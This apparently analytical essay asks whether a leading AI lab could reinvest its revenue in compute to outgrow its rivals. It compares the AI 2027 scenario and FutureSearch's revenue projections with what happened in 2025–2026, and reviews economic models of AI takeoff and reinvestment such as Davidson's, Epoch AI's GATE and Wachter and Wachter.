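OpenBrain's lead comes mostly from research done by its own AI. Early in 2026, AI assistants speed up the company's progress on algorithms by 50 percent. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides to use Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of that progress, for research instead of releasing it. The speed-up reaches tenfold by June and fiftyfold by September. In Dean's forecast, the share of compute that serves customers falls from 28 percent in 2026 to 13 percent at the end of 2027, while the share for research experiments rises from 6 to 35 percent.

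In July 2027, other American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by selling a cheaper, weaker version of its best model. Its rivals are still only about six months behind, but OpenBrain now makes roughly a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month.

The US government also considers seizing the trailing companies' data centers and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. OpenBrain could not buy that much compute that quickly with its revenue.

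### Where would $100 billion come from?

FutureSearch, which helped write parts of the scenario, asked whether a lab could earn enough to pay for all this. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* describes how OpenAI's revenue could reach about $100 billion a year by mid-2027.

| Source | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8x |
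| Tools for office workers | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6x |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125x |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14.3x |

FutureSearch's text gives the total as $99 billion. The table leaves out the fees software developers pay for direct access to OpenAI's models, which might account for the missing $4.5 billion.

FutureSearch expected agents to work as personal assistants, customer service staff, analysts, software engineers and researchers, and expected OpenAI to charge a large fraction of a human salary for each. It also argued that the record time for a company to reach $100 billion in yearly revenue had been falling by 40 percent a decade, so a new record would fit the trend.

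Agents did become the fastest-growing product, but most of the money has come from only one of these five occupations, software engineering. Claude Code's revenue run rate rose about 30-fold in the 11 months to August 2026, to nearly $15 billion, faster than the roughly ninefold annual growth in agent revenue on FutureSearch's path. Customer service has only recently become a noticeable part of AI spending, and firms still assign most of their AI spending to engineering teams.

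FutureSearch ruled out direct access to models as a major source of growth, but usage charges, which include such access, bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. The mismatch is partly due to how the revenue is classified, because a company that pays for tokens to run a coding agent is buying the kind of work FutureSearch had in mind. However, the labs charge for that work by the token, not as a share of a salary.

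FutureSearch's forecast for consumer revenue may have been too low. If consumers still account for a third of OpenAI's run rate of roughly $50 billion, they bring in about $17 billion a year, already more than the forecast for mid-2027.

### Were the numbers plausible?

*Comments on “AI 2027”*, an early critique, observed that $140 billion in 2027 was more than OpenAI's own forecast for 2029, which was then a little over $125 billion. Other critics objected that Dean had drawn a trend through only two data points, OpenAI's $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024. FutureSearch had also estimated that OpenAI had 27 million paying subscribers in April 2025, when the true number was 20 million. The critics argued that if its method overstated growth in the one period anyone could check, it would probably overstate later growth too.

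The scenario's defenders replied that the forecast was conditional on a company having AI that could do a skilled worker's job. In that case, they argued, $140 billion might even be too low, since Microsoft's office software and related products already brought in around $100 billion a year. They added that OpenBrain stood for whichever company was ahead, so a forecast for OpenAI alone was the wrong comparison.

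One critic accepted the scenario's AI capabilities for the sake of argument but doubted that revenue would follow as quickly, because large companies often take more than nine months to agree to a software contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A lab with a technical lead of three to nine months could therefore lose it before most of these customers had signed.

The record so far favors the defenders. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calculated that AI 2027 implied a run rate of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. The table also includes the compute figures given earlier and results from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a review by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario.

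| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $14 billion | about $13 billion (OpenAI) |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Compute bill in 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold |
| Run rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
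| Compute bill in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI), at least $29 billion (Anthropic) |

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.3 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the full-year total will be about $50 billion, more than either of the scenario's figures. Anthropic's September run rate would still be about $39 billion after a 40 percent cut to allow for cloud sales, roughly what the scenario implied.

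The forecasts for 2027 are also achievable. If Anthropic's run rate keeps growing at 2.4x a year, as it did between July and October, it will pass $100 billion around the end of January, five months before FutureSearch's date. Revenue of $140 billion in 2027 would require growth of about 2.2x a year. OpenAI, the company FutureSearch wrote about, would have to double its run rate between the end of November and the end of June to meet FutureSearch's forecast.

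The critics' point about slow contracts was reasonable, but it mattered less than they expected. A company that already pays by the token can increase its spending tenfold without negotiating a new contract, and Anthropic's existing customers did much of the buying in 2026. The critics were right that FutureSearch relied too heavily on OpenAI keeping its lead. Two data points were also a poor basis for a forecast, even though the forecast proved accurate. Dean expected revenue growth to slow gradually, but it sped up until August 2026 and then slowed abruptly.

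Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast even though the technology advanced more slowly than predicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had been about 65 percent as fast as they had forecast. By August they had raised their estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

The technology may be even further behind in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The scenario implied that AI could by now complete, with an 80 percent success rate, tasks more than 110 times as long as those it handles inside the two companies. Part of this gap arises because the scenario extrapolated from tidy benchmark tasks, which are easier for AI than daily work. But the labs have evidently earned the revenue projected for OpenBrain with less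 capable AI, so high sales are weak evidence that the rest of the scenario is on schedule.

In the scenario, OpenBrain has both the most revenue and the most compute. In 2026, Anthropic had the most revenue, but OpenAI was planning to spend much more on compute. The scenario's figures for a leading company's revenue and spending were about right, but they matched different companies.

### The labs' own projections

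Forecasters with no stake in the labs underestimated revenue. Todd reports that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Their combined run rate passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading labs may be too high.

The labs also underestimated their growth in 2026. By the end of September, OpenAI had booked $22.4 billion in revenue, more than three-quarters of what it had budgeted for the whole year. Anthropic had projected growth of fourfold or less, but in those nine months it took in more than seven times its 2025 total.

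Anthropic's forecasts of its losses were also too pessimistic. Fortune (2025) describes documents from November 2025 in which Anthropic expected to use up cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and to break even in 2028. It made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, and its operations brought in cash over the first nine months of that year.

OpenAI planned to rely on investors for much longer. In the same documents, it expected its 2028 operating loss to equal about three-quarters of that year's revenue, mainly because of compute. It was therefore planning to buy far more compute than its revenue could cover, in the hope that revenue would catch up later.

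In public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more optimistic about sales. Ma (2025) reports that when a podcast host asked him how a company with $13 billion in revenue could promise to spend $1.4 trillion, Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion. He suggested it could reach $100 billion by 2027. Documents that Fortune described less than two weeks later put 2025 sales at $13 billion.

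By February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors that it expected more than $280 billion in revenue in 2030 and about $600 billion in compute spending by then (Fortune, 2026). To grow from $13 billion to $280 billion in five years, revenue would have to multiply by about 1.85 each year, far less than the threefold growth in AI 2027. OpenAI would presumably have forecast more if it believed its sales were about to far outpace every competitor's.

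### Do other scenarios have a single leader?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extrapolated OpenAI's early growth and suggested that a large technology company might earn $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level in July, but neither has done so alone. Aschenbrenner used revenue mainly to argue that companies would be willing to pay for ever larger data centers. In his account, the decisive speed-up comes when AI automates AI research. By then the US government has taken charge of the leading project, and a company's market share matters little from that point on.

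Europe 2031, a later scenario about Europe's place in AI, compares regions instead of companies. Its *Compute Forecast* contains no revenue figures, but projects that global AI data center capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031. The United States would have a little under 70 percent of it, China 15 percent and Europe 5 percent. The forecast relies on announced building projects and the supply of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It projects that capacity growth will slow from 2.2x a year to 1.25x by 2031, so a lab whose revenue kept tripling would soon have to take most of its new compute from other users.

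AI 2040, a later publication from the AI 2027 team, describes the kind of international agreement the team would prefer to a race. If governments limited the compute that labs could use to develop AI, a lab could not openly use extra revenue to extend its lead.

No company in these scenarios wins mainly by outselling its competitors. AI 2027 comes closest, because OpenBrain's revenue covers its growing compute bill. But a lab with the same automated researchers and a rich enough parent company could follow nearly the same path without selling anything.

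### Using revenue to predict automated coding

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now also uses revenue to measure how capable AI has become. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) included a very simple forecast that started with frontier labs' revenue of about $20 billion and assumed growth of 4.1x a year, reaching $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this forecast some weight but warned that revenue trends often change and that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate human-level AI.

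By April 2026, sales had helped persuade forecasters at the AI Futures Project to expect faster progress. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth and the $2.5 billion run rate that Claude Code reached nine months after its release. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

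In August the group made revenue a formal part of its model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, relate the leading lab's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

R₀ and E₀ are today's revenue and index score, and R is the revenue expected at a score of E. The forecasters guess the leading lab's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder, then use the formula to find the matching score. They use the rest of the model to estimate when AI will reach that score.

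This lets the forecast respond to changes in the pace of research. In August the index was rising by about 15 points a year, which corresponds to tenfold annual revenue growth. If a shortage of data centers slowed the rise to 10 points a year, revenue would grow 4.6-fold annually. But the formula doesn't cap revenue growth. If automated research raised the index by 30 points in a year, the formula would predict a hundredfold increase in revenue, and employers could hardly expand their spending that fast, however good the AI was.

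Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the authors expected a slowdown and used a current rate of 5x to 7x a year. The table shows how much the answer depends on the growth rate for a lab that starts at $65 billion in annual revenue. The revenue thresholds are only examples.

| Yearly growth | Years to $500 billion | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
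| 2.4x | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 5x | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 7x | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

If revenue grows 5x to 7x a year, making the threshold six times higher delays the date it is reached by only about a year. If growth slows to 2.4x a year, Anthropic's recent rate, the wait roughly doubles. Growth of 5x to 7x a year would have taken Anthropic to between $97 billion and $106 billion by the end of October, but the company reached $81 billion.

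The authors acknowledge that a lab's revenue also depends on its margins and on how much of its compute it uses for customers, which the formula omits. Even if those stayed the same, they say, revenue might not keep rising exponentially with the index. They also consider revenue a less direct measure of programming ability than the other two inputs, the length of the coding tasks AI can complete and how much AI speeds up the labs' own programmers. They give the most weight to the speed-up.

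All three inputs gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed. The three inputs are also not fully independent, since better coding agents raise all of them.

This model uses revenue to help estimate how close AI is to automating programming, but it takes the growth of compute from a separate projection. A lab that earned more than expected would therefore appear more advanced in the model without getting any extra chips.

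### The November 2026 update

Three months later, the group sharply shortened its forecasts for reasons that had little to do with revenue. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

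All the update's authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main new methods extrapolate AI's research judgement, its effect on researchers' productivity and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that it can automate. None of these methods uses revenue, but revenue may still influence the forecasts somewhat through the older model, which the authors adjusted to match METR's findings.

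Under this forecast, a leading lab would have very little time to get ahead by using revenue to buy more chips, so it would have to rely mainly on chips it already has or has ordered.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts such a rapid timetable, pointing out that METR measured progress in AI research, which may not carry over to fields where data are harder to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that extra compute for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the acceleration depended more on money than the November forecast implies, and much of that money could have come from sales.

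## What do economic models say about reinvesting AI earnings in compute?

Economists and AI researchers have built several models of an economy that puts AI to work and spends part of the extra output on more compute. Most of these models treat the whole economy as a single investor. They can show how fast AI might spread and how much compute the world would buy, but not which company would own that compute.

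### The equations the models share

Let K now stand for the world's stock of compute. How much work it can do also depends on software, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Researchers multiply the two to get effective compute, C:

C = E × K

E is the efficiency of software compared with a starting year. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, rises with C. Total output, Y, rises with f and with the number of AI workers the world's chips can run. A share s of output buys new compute at price p, and a fraction d of the old compute drops out each year:

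ΔK = sY/p − dK

Whether growth speeds up depends on how strongly extra compute raises output. Suppose output is proportional to K^b, where K is the stock of compute. The world starts with 100 units, and each year it buys 50 more and retires a fifth of its stock.

| b | Yearly growth with 100 units | Yearly growth with 400 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 80% |

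Growth slows if b is below 1, stays steady if it is 1, and speeds up if it is above 1. More chips doing the same tasks tend to push b below 1, because the work loses value as it becomes plentiful. Larger models that can do new tasks push b up. Cheaper chips and better software can speed up growth even when b is below 1, because the same money buys more effective compute.

Tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest. If AI designs drugs in minutes but people still have to run the clinical trials, the number of approved drugs depends mainly on the trials. A common way to express this is that automating a share f of all tasks can multiply output by at most

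1/(1 − f)^(1 + 1/r)

where r measures how poorly extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, guesses that r is 0.5, which makes the power 3.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 2x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

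The smallest gain comes from people moving to the tasks that remain. If AI does half of all tasks, twice as many people can work on each of the others. The largest gain assumes unlimited AI workers, so once AI does half of all tasks, buying more chips can't raise output more than eightfold unless it also leads to AI that can do some of the other half.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Davidson's three-year forecast for takeoff comes from a computer model of cognitive tasks, meaning anything a person does with the brain or could do remotely. The forecast starts when AI can do a fifth of these tasks. Davidson estimates that AI able to do all of them would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The length of takeoff is roughly this gap in compute divided by the speed at which training runs grow.

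Training runs grow through better software, cheaper computing and higher spending. Davidson assumes that spending speeds up once AI in the model could readily do about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, when companies and governments "wake up" to its economic potential. Global spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years. The share of those chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Spending on hardware research grows 17 percent a year and spending on software research 25 percent.

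These growth rates are judgements based on the chip industry's past growth, wartime production and other evidence. Davidson did not estimate what AI companies would earn. He notes that labs might reinvest their revenue or attract investors with impressive demonstrations, and he chose one growth rate to cover both. In the model, AI's output increases spending on compute only by making the whole economy larger. If AI raises world economic growth from 3 to 7 percent a year, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster. The model therefore assumes most of the increase in spending instead of deriving it from AI revenue.

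AI has a much larger effect by speeding up research. In the full model, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without any automation, and about five if AI does a growing share of software research, hardware research and other work. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs and got a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, an undated online account of another version, gives a median of 3.6 years.

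The world economy grows very fast near the end of these simulations. Ten years before AI can do every cognitive task, output doubles every 21 years. Two years before, it doubles every 2.4 years, and in the final year, in about eight months. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because the model lets employers use new AI immediately. In practice, deployment has taken much longer.

Physical capital also limits growth in the model. Davidson guesses that without new machines or buildings, unlimited AI workers would raise world output only about sixfold, though they could speed up hardware research perhaps a hundredfold.

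Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research has doubled software efficiency about 1.25 times. Because this figure is above 1, if AI did all the research and better software let the same chips run more AI researchers, each improvement would bring the next one sooner, without any new chips. Davidson thinks this is more likely than not once AI can do all cognitive work, although a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent it. If he is right, a lab's revenue would matter mainly before that point, when it could still pay for the chips that will run the AI researchers.

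### GATE and the cost of expanding quickly

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates how fast investment grows, whereas Davidson chose the rate himself. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and other capital such as factories. The planner tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over many decades, giving less weight to later consumption. The planner may therefore buy a chip that earns nothing yet if it will help automate valuable work in ten years.

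In the technical paper *GATE* (2025), AI does a small fixed share of tasks until training compute passes a threshold. Each tenfold increase after that automates the same additional share, until AI can do every task. If AI starts with 10 percent of tasks and full automation takes 10,000 times the threshold compute, each tenfold increase adds 22.5 percentage points. A lab can also let a smaller model think for longer. By default, 100 times as much compute per task makes up for a training run one-tenth the size. GATE's planner therefore has to divide chips between training better models and running existing ones, much as a lab does.

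GATE makes rapid expansion expensive because chip factories and their suppliers cannot grow quickly. Let g be the amount of new compute added per year, as a fraction of the existing stock. With the default settings, the average cost of new compute compared with its normal price is

((1 + 2g)^4 − 1)/(8g)

| New compute per year, as a share of the stock | Average cost compared with the normal price |
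|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3x |
| 50% | 3.8x |
| 100% | 10x |
| 200% | 39x |

About 30 percent of the stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so the planner has to keep buying just to keep the stock from shrinking.

The formula seems to exaggerate the cost of fast growth, at least for the mid-2020s. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Even if that growth was steady through the year, the formula implies that new compute cost about 18 times the normal price, but prices did not rise nearly that much. Perhaps chipmakers could grow so quickly because AI still used a small part of the world's manufacturing capacity, so they could switch over lines that made other chips. That would become harder as AI's share rose.

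Despite these costs, the planner invests heavily. Epoch AI reports that spending on compute may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level when GATE came out. In the model, world economic growth rises to between two and 20 times its usual 3 percent a year while automation spreads, and the world can automate most tasks within two decades. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

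In 2026 the world spent almost 1 percent of its output on AI chips and data centers, a twentieth of what the planner in GATE would have chosen. One reason is that real investors have doubts about whether automation will succeed, while the planner knows it will. Another is that the planner counts all the benefits of a better model, including those that go to a lab's customers and rivals instead of the lab. GATE has optional settings for investors' doubts and for research that benefits other companies, and both reduce investment.

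In GATE, extra research spending also speeds up software progress much less than in Davidson's model. Doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10 percent, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by 20 percent. To keep progress steady, the budget has to grow almost fivefold every time efficiency doubles. GATE assumes that money is a poor substitute for more research labor, which is plausible when skilled researchers are scarce. If AI does the research, a bigger budget may buy more research labor directly, in which case the 10 percent figure would be much too low.

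Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the GATE paper for Epoch AI, thought it handled earning money from automation and investing it in chip factories better than earlier models did. But he objected that GATE in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, which might change how quickly factories can be built. He expected a much faster takeoff than in GATE's most aggressive preset. He also pointed out that the model doesn't separately account for compute used in research experiments, which probably exceeded the compute used for training or for serving customers. Labs still use a large part of their compute for research, so this is a serious omission for anyone asking what a lab would do with more chips.

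### What capital spending implies about expected profits

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start with actual investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle and ask what would justify it, rather than predicting investment from assumptions about AI. The five companies' combined capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put it at $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. The companies' capital spending, most of it for AI, is forecast to roughly double in one year, whereas Davidson had assumed that world spending on AI chips would double every three years after the "wake-up".

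Wachter and Wachter do not forecast each company's profits. They assume that the companies invest until the last dollar only just pays for itself:

extra output from the last dollar of capital = required return + depreciation

If investors require a return of 10 percent a year and a data center loses 30 percent of its value a year, the last dollar invested in it has to bring in 40 cents a year. Assuming that companies expect only the required return is cautious, because a higher expected return would imply a larger boom.

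In the model, the amount of capital that companies want is proportional to the productivity of the AI sector. Suppose they have $500 billion of AI capital and spend $150 billion a year to replace the 30 percent that wears out. If productivity then rises 2.7-fold, they will want $1.35 trillion of capital. To reach that level in one year, they must spend $850 billion on expansion plus the usual $150 billion on replacement. The total of $1 trillion is close to the estimate for 2027. Wachter and Wachter's own calculation likewise gives a productivity boom of about 2.7-fold.

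A boom of that size would add about 5 percentage points to total US economic growth by 2030. But industry forecasts suggested that companies were preparing for more, so Wachter and Wachter added a two-year period with a 50 percent chance each year of another boom of the same size. This gives a 25 percent chance of no further boom, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. If both happen, AI-sector productivity rises to about 20 times its starting level. The extra growth by 2030 in this most extreme case is 58 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but about 40 according to its introduction. AI's share of the economy ranges from 8 to 39 percent.

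Wachter and Wachter use stock prices to estimate a 4 percent chance of another boom in each year after 2030. On the expected path, AI adds 30 percentage points to growth by 2050 in the moderate case and 200 points in the most extreme case.

Companies' spending shows what they expect, or at least what they are willing to bet on, and they can be wrong. The forecast also depends partly on the AI labs' plans. Part of Amazon's expected spending in 2027 comes from contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have promised payments that they will fund with future sales and money from investors. If the labs are too optimistic, Amazon's capital spending will look too optimistic as well.

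Competition weakens the inference further. Suppose two cloud companies share a market worth $100 billion a year, and each believes that a new $50 billion data center would let it take $30 billion a year from the other. Both may build even if the market doesn't grow and AI doesn't become more productive. Wachter and Wachter treat the AI sector as one investor, so under their method this spending would indicate a coming boom. Their method leaves out the possibility that companies are investing to take customers from each other, which is what matters for one lab's lead.

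### Why do the results differ so much?

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary far more than the models above suggest. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles 14 of them. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that if AI could do all work within 20 years, growth would reach about 18 percent a year and wages would eventually fall by about 85 percent. Another economist, Daron Acemoglu, estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.71 percent in total over a decade.

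Most of this difference comes from how many tasks AI takes over. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. If we put 4.6 percent into Davidson's formula, output can rise by at most 15 percent, even with unlimited free AI workers. Acemoglu's figure is lower still because he assumed that automation saves 27 percent of labor costs on each task. In Davidson's model and in GATE, the main effect of reinvesting in compute is that AI can do more tasks, but Acemoglu's calculation does not include this effect.

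The models also differ on the tasks that are hardest for AI to do. GATE assumes that software alone can eventually replace people at everything, including physical work, although Epoch AI acknowledges that this would require robots and other equipment. Wachter and Wachter mention work by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu in which intelligence and physical production depend on each other so heavily that growth from AI eventually stalls. In that case, b falls well below 1, and each extra dollar of AI earnings produces less growth than the one before.

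Cunningham reports that GATE's default settings produce growth of 30 percent a year by 2035, but quotes Ege Erdil, one of the model's creators, as saying he does not personally predict such growth in the United States within ten years. This difference is a good reason to give little weight to GATE's dates and to use the model instead to study how the parts of the loop affect one another.

### What can a model without companies say about a leader?

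*GATE* lists among its model's main limitations that it lacks both competing AI companies and prices. If the world's compute grows tenfold, the model gives the same result whether ten labs each expand their compute tenfold or one lab buys all the new compute.

The GATE model helps show how a leader's expansion would affect its rivals, because the steep cost of growing quickly falls on every buyer. Suppose the leader owns 15 percent of the world's compute and doubles its share of the hardware in a year, while all other owners expand theirs by 30 percent. Under GATE's formula for the whole market, new compute would cost 3.0 times its normal price, compared with 2.3 times if the leader had also expanded by 30 percent. If everyone pays the same price, the leader's growth makes its rivals' new chips 30 percent more expensive, so the leader bears only part of the cost of its own expansion.

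### Could one country outgrow the world?

Davidson asked about differences in growth directly in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth then gets faster as the economy gets larger:

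Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets the speed. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another and k is 0.1.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

Both economies follow the same growth path, but the larger one is further along it. With exponential growth, it would have stayed twice as large. The formula gives infinite output for the larger economy after five years, so some physical limit must slow growth before then.

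Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow together as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had the same technology, the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest alone. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a comparable gain would give the United States about 70 percent.

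No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still produce more than all other countries combined, and could recover within weeks or months if growth had become fast enough. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

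Davidson considers technological diffusion, the spread of inventions to other countries, the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Followers can copy the leader's discoveries, train their own models on its AI's answers, or take apart its robots. Much of the world's machinery and labor is also outside the leading country. American AI, for example, would probably earn the most by telling German workers how to build better machines in German factories, and the new machines would then be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that a country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, and that a group of allies seems more likely to succeed than a single country.

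Leaks might become easier to prevent. When the essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader replied that once AI does the research, no person would need to know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. Even then, competitors could learn from any product the leader sold.

### Does the argument work for a company?

The trade objection is much stronger for a lab than for the United States, because a lab depends on other companies for both its revenue and its chips. Anthropic's revenue run rate in October 2026 was less than a thousandth of world output, and a lab would have to become hundreds of times larger before it could outgrow everyone else on its own.

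Temporarily giving up trade would also be much harder for a lab than for a country, which would still have farms, power stations and factories if it closed its borders. A lab that stopped selling would lose its revenue, and if it could not buy chips either, it would have only about half of its compute left after two years at GATE's rate of depreciation. Withdrawing would be viable only if the lab already had enough chips and cash, and if its AI researchers could improve their own software quickly enough to make up for the loss.

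According to Forethought's essay, diffusion would probably be less of a problem for a company than for a government, because a company's managers can decide which sales to refuse, while a government would have to restrain thousands of competing firms. But a lab that refuses sales would lose ground to those that sell, as Christiano argued.

Competition also affects who profits from trade with the leader. In Davidson's German example, a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several companies offer similar AI, the German factory owners may keep most of the gains instead.

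Davidson considers it unlikely, but "surprisingly plausible", that one company could outgrow the world. In his scenario, the company automates AI research before anyone else and gains a temporary lead in software, which its revenue strengthens. It then buys most of the world's AI compute, either because its demonstrations attract far more investment or because its algorithms get more value from each chip. If its software let it earn four times as much per chip as its rivals, it could outbid them all and still make a large profit.

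The company would then control nearly all the world's best AI workers but own very little of its machinery. Davidson estimates the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, so the company could not simply buy more than everyone else has. It would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of them and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally expected them to double about once a year, in which case reaching $400 trillion would take almost nine years. He later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible if AI had first improved its own software far beyond human level.

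Rivals might automate their own research during those months or years, and a government would have strong national security reasons to step in. A national government can stop regions that fear being left behind from breaking away, but a lab could not stop its suppliers from raising prices or ending contracts until it could make its own chips and electricity.
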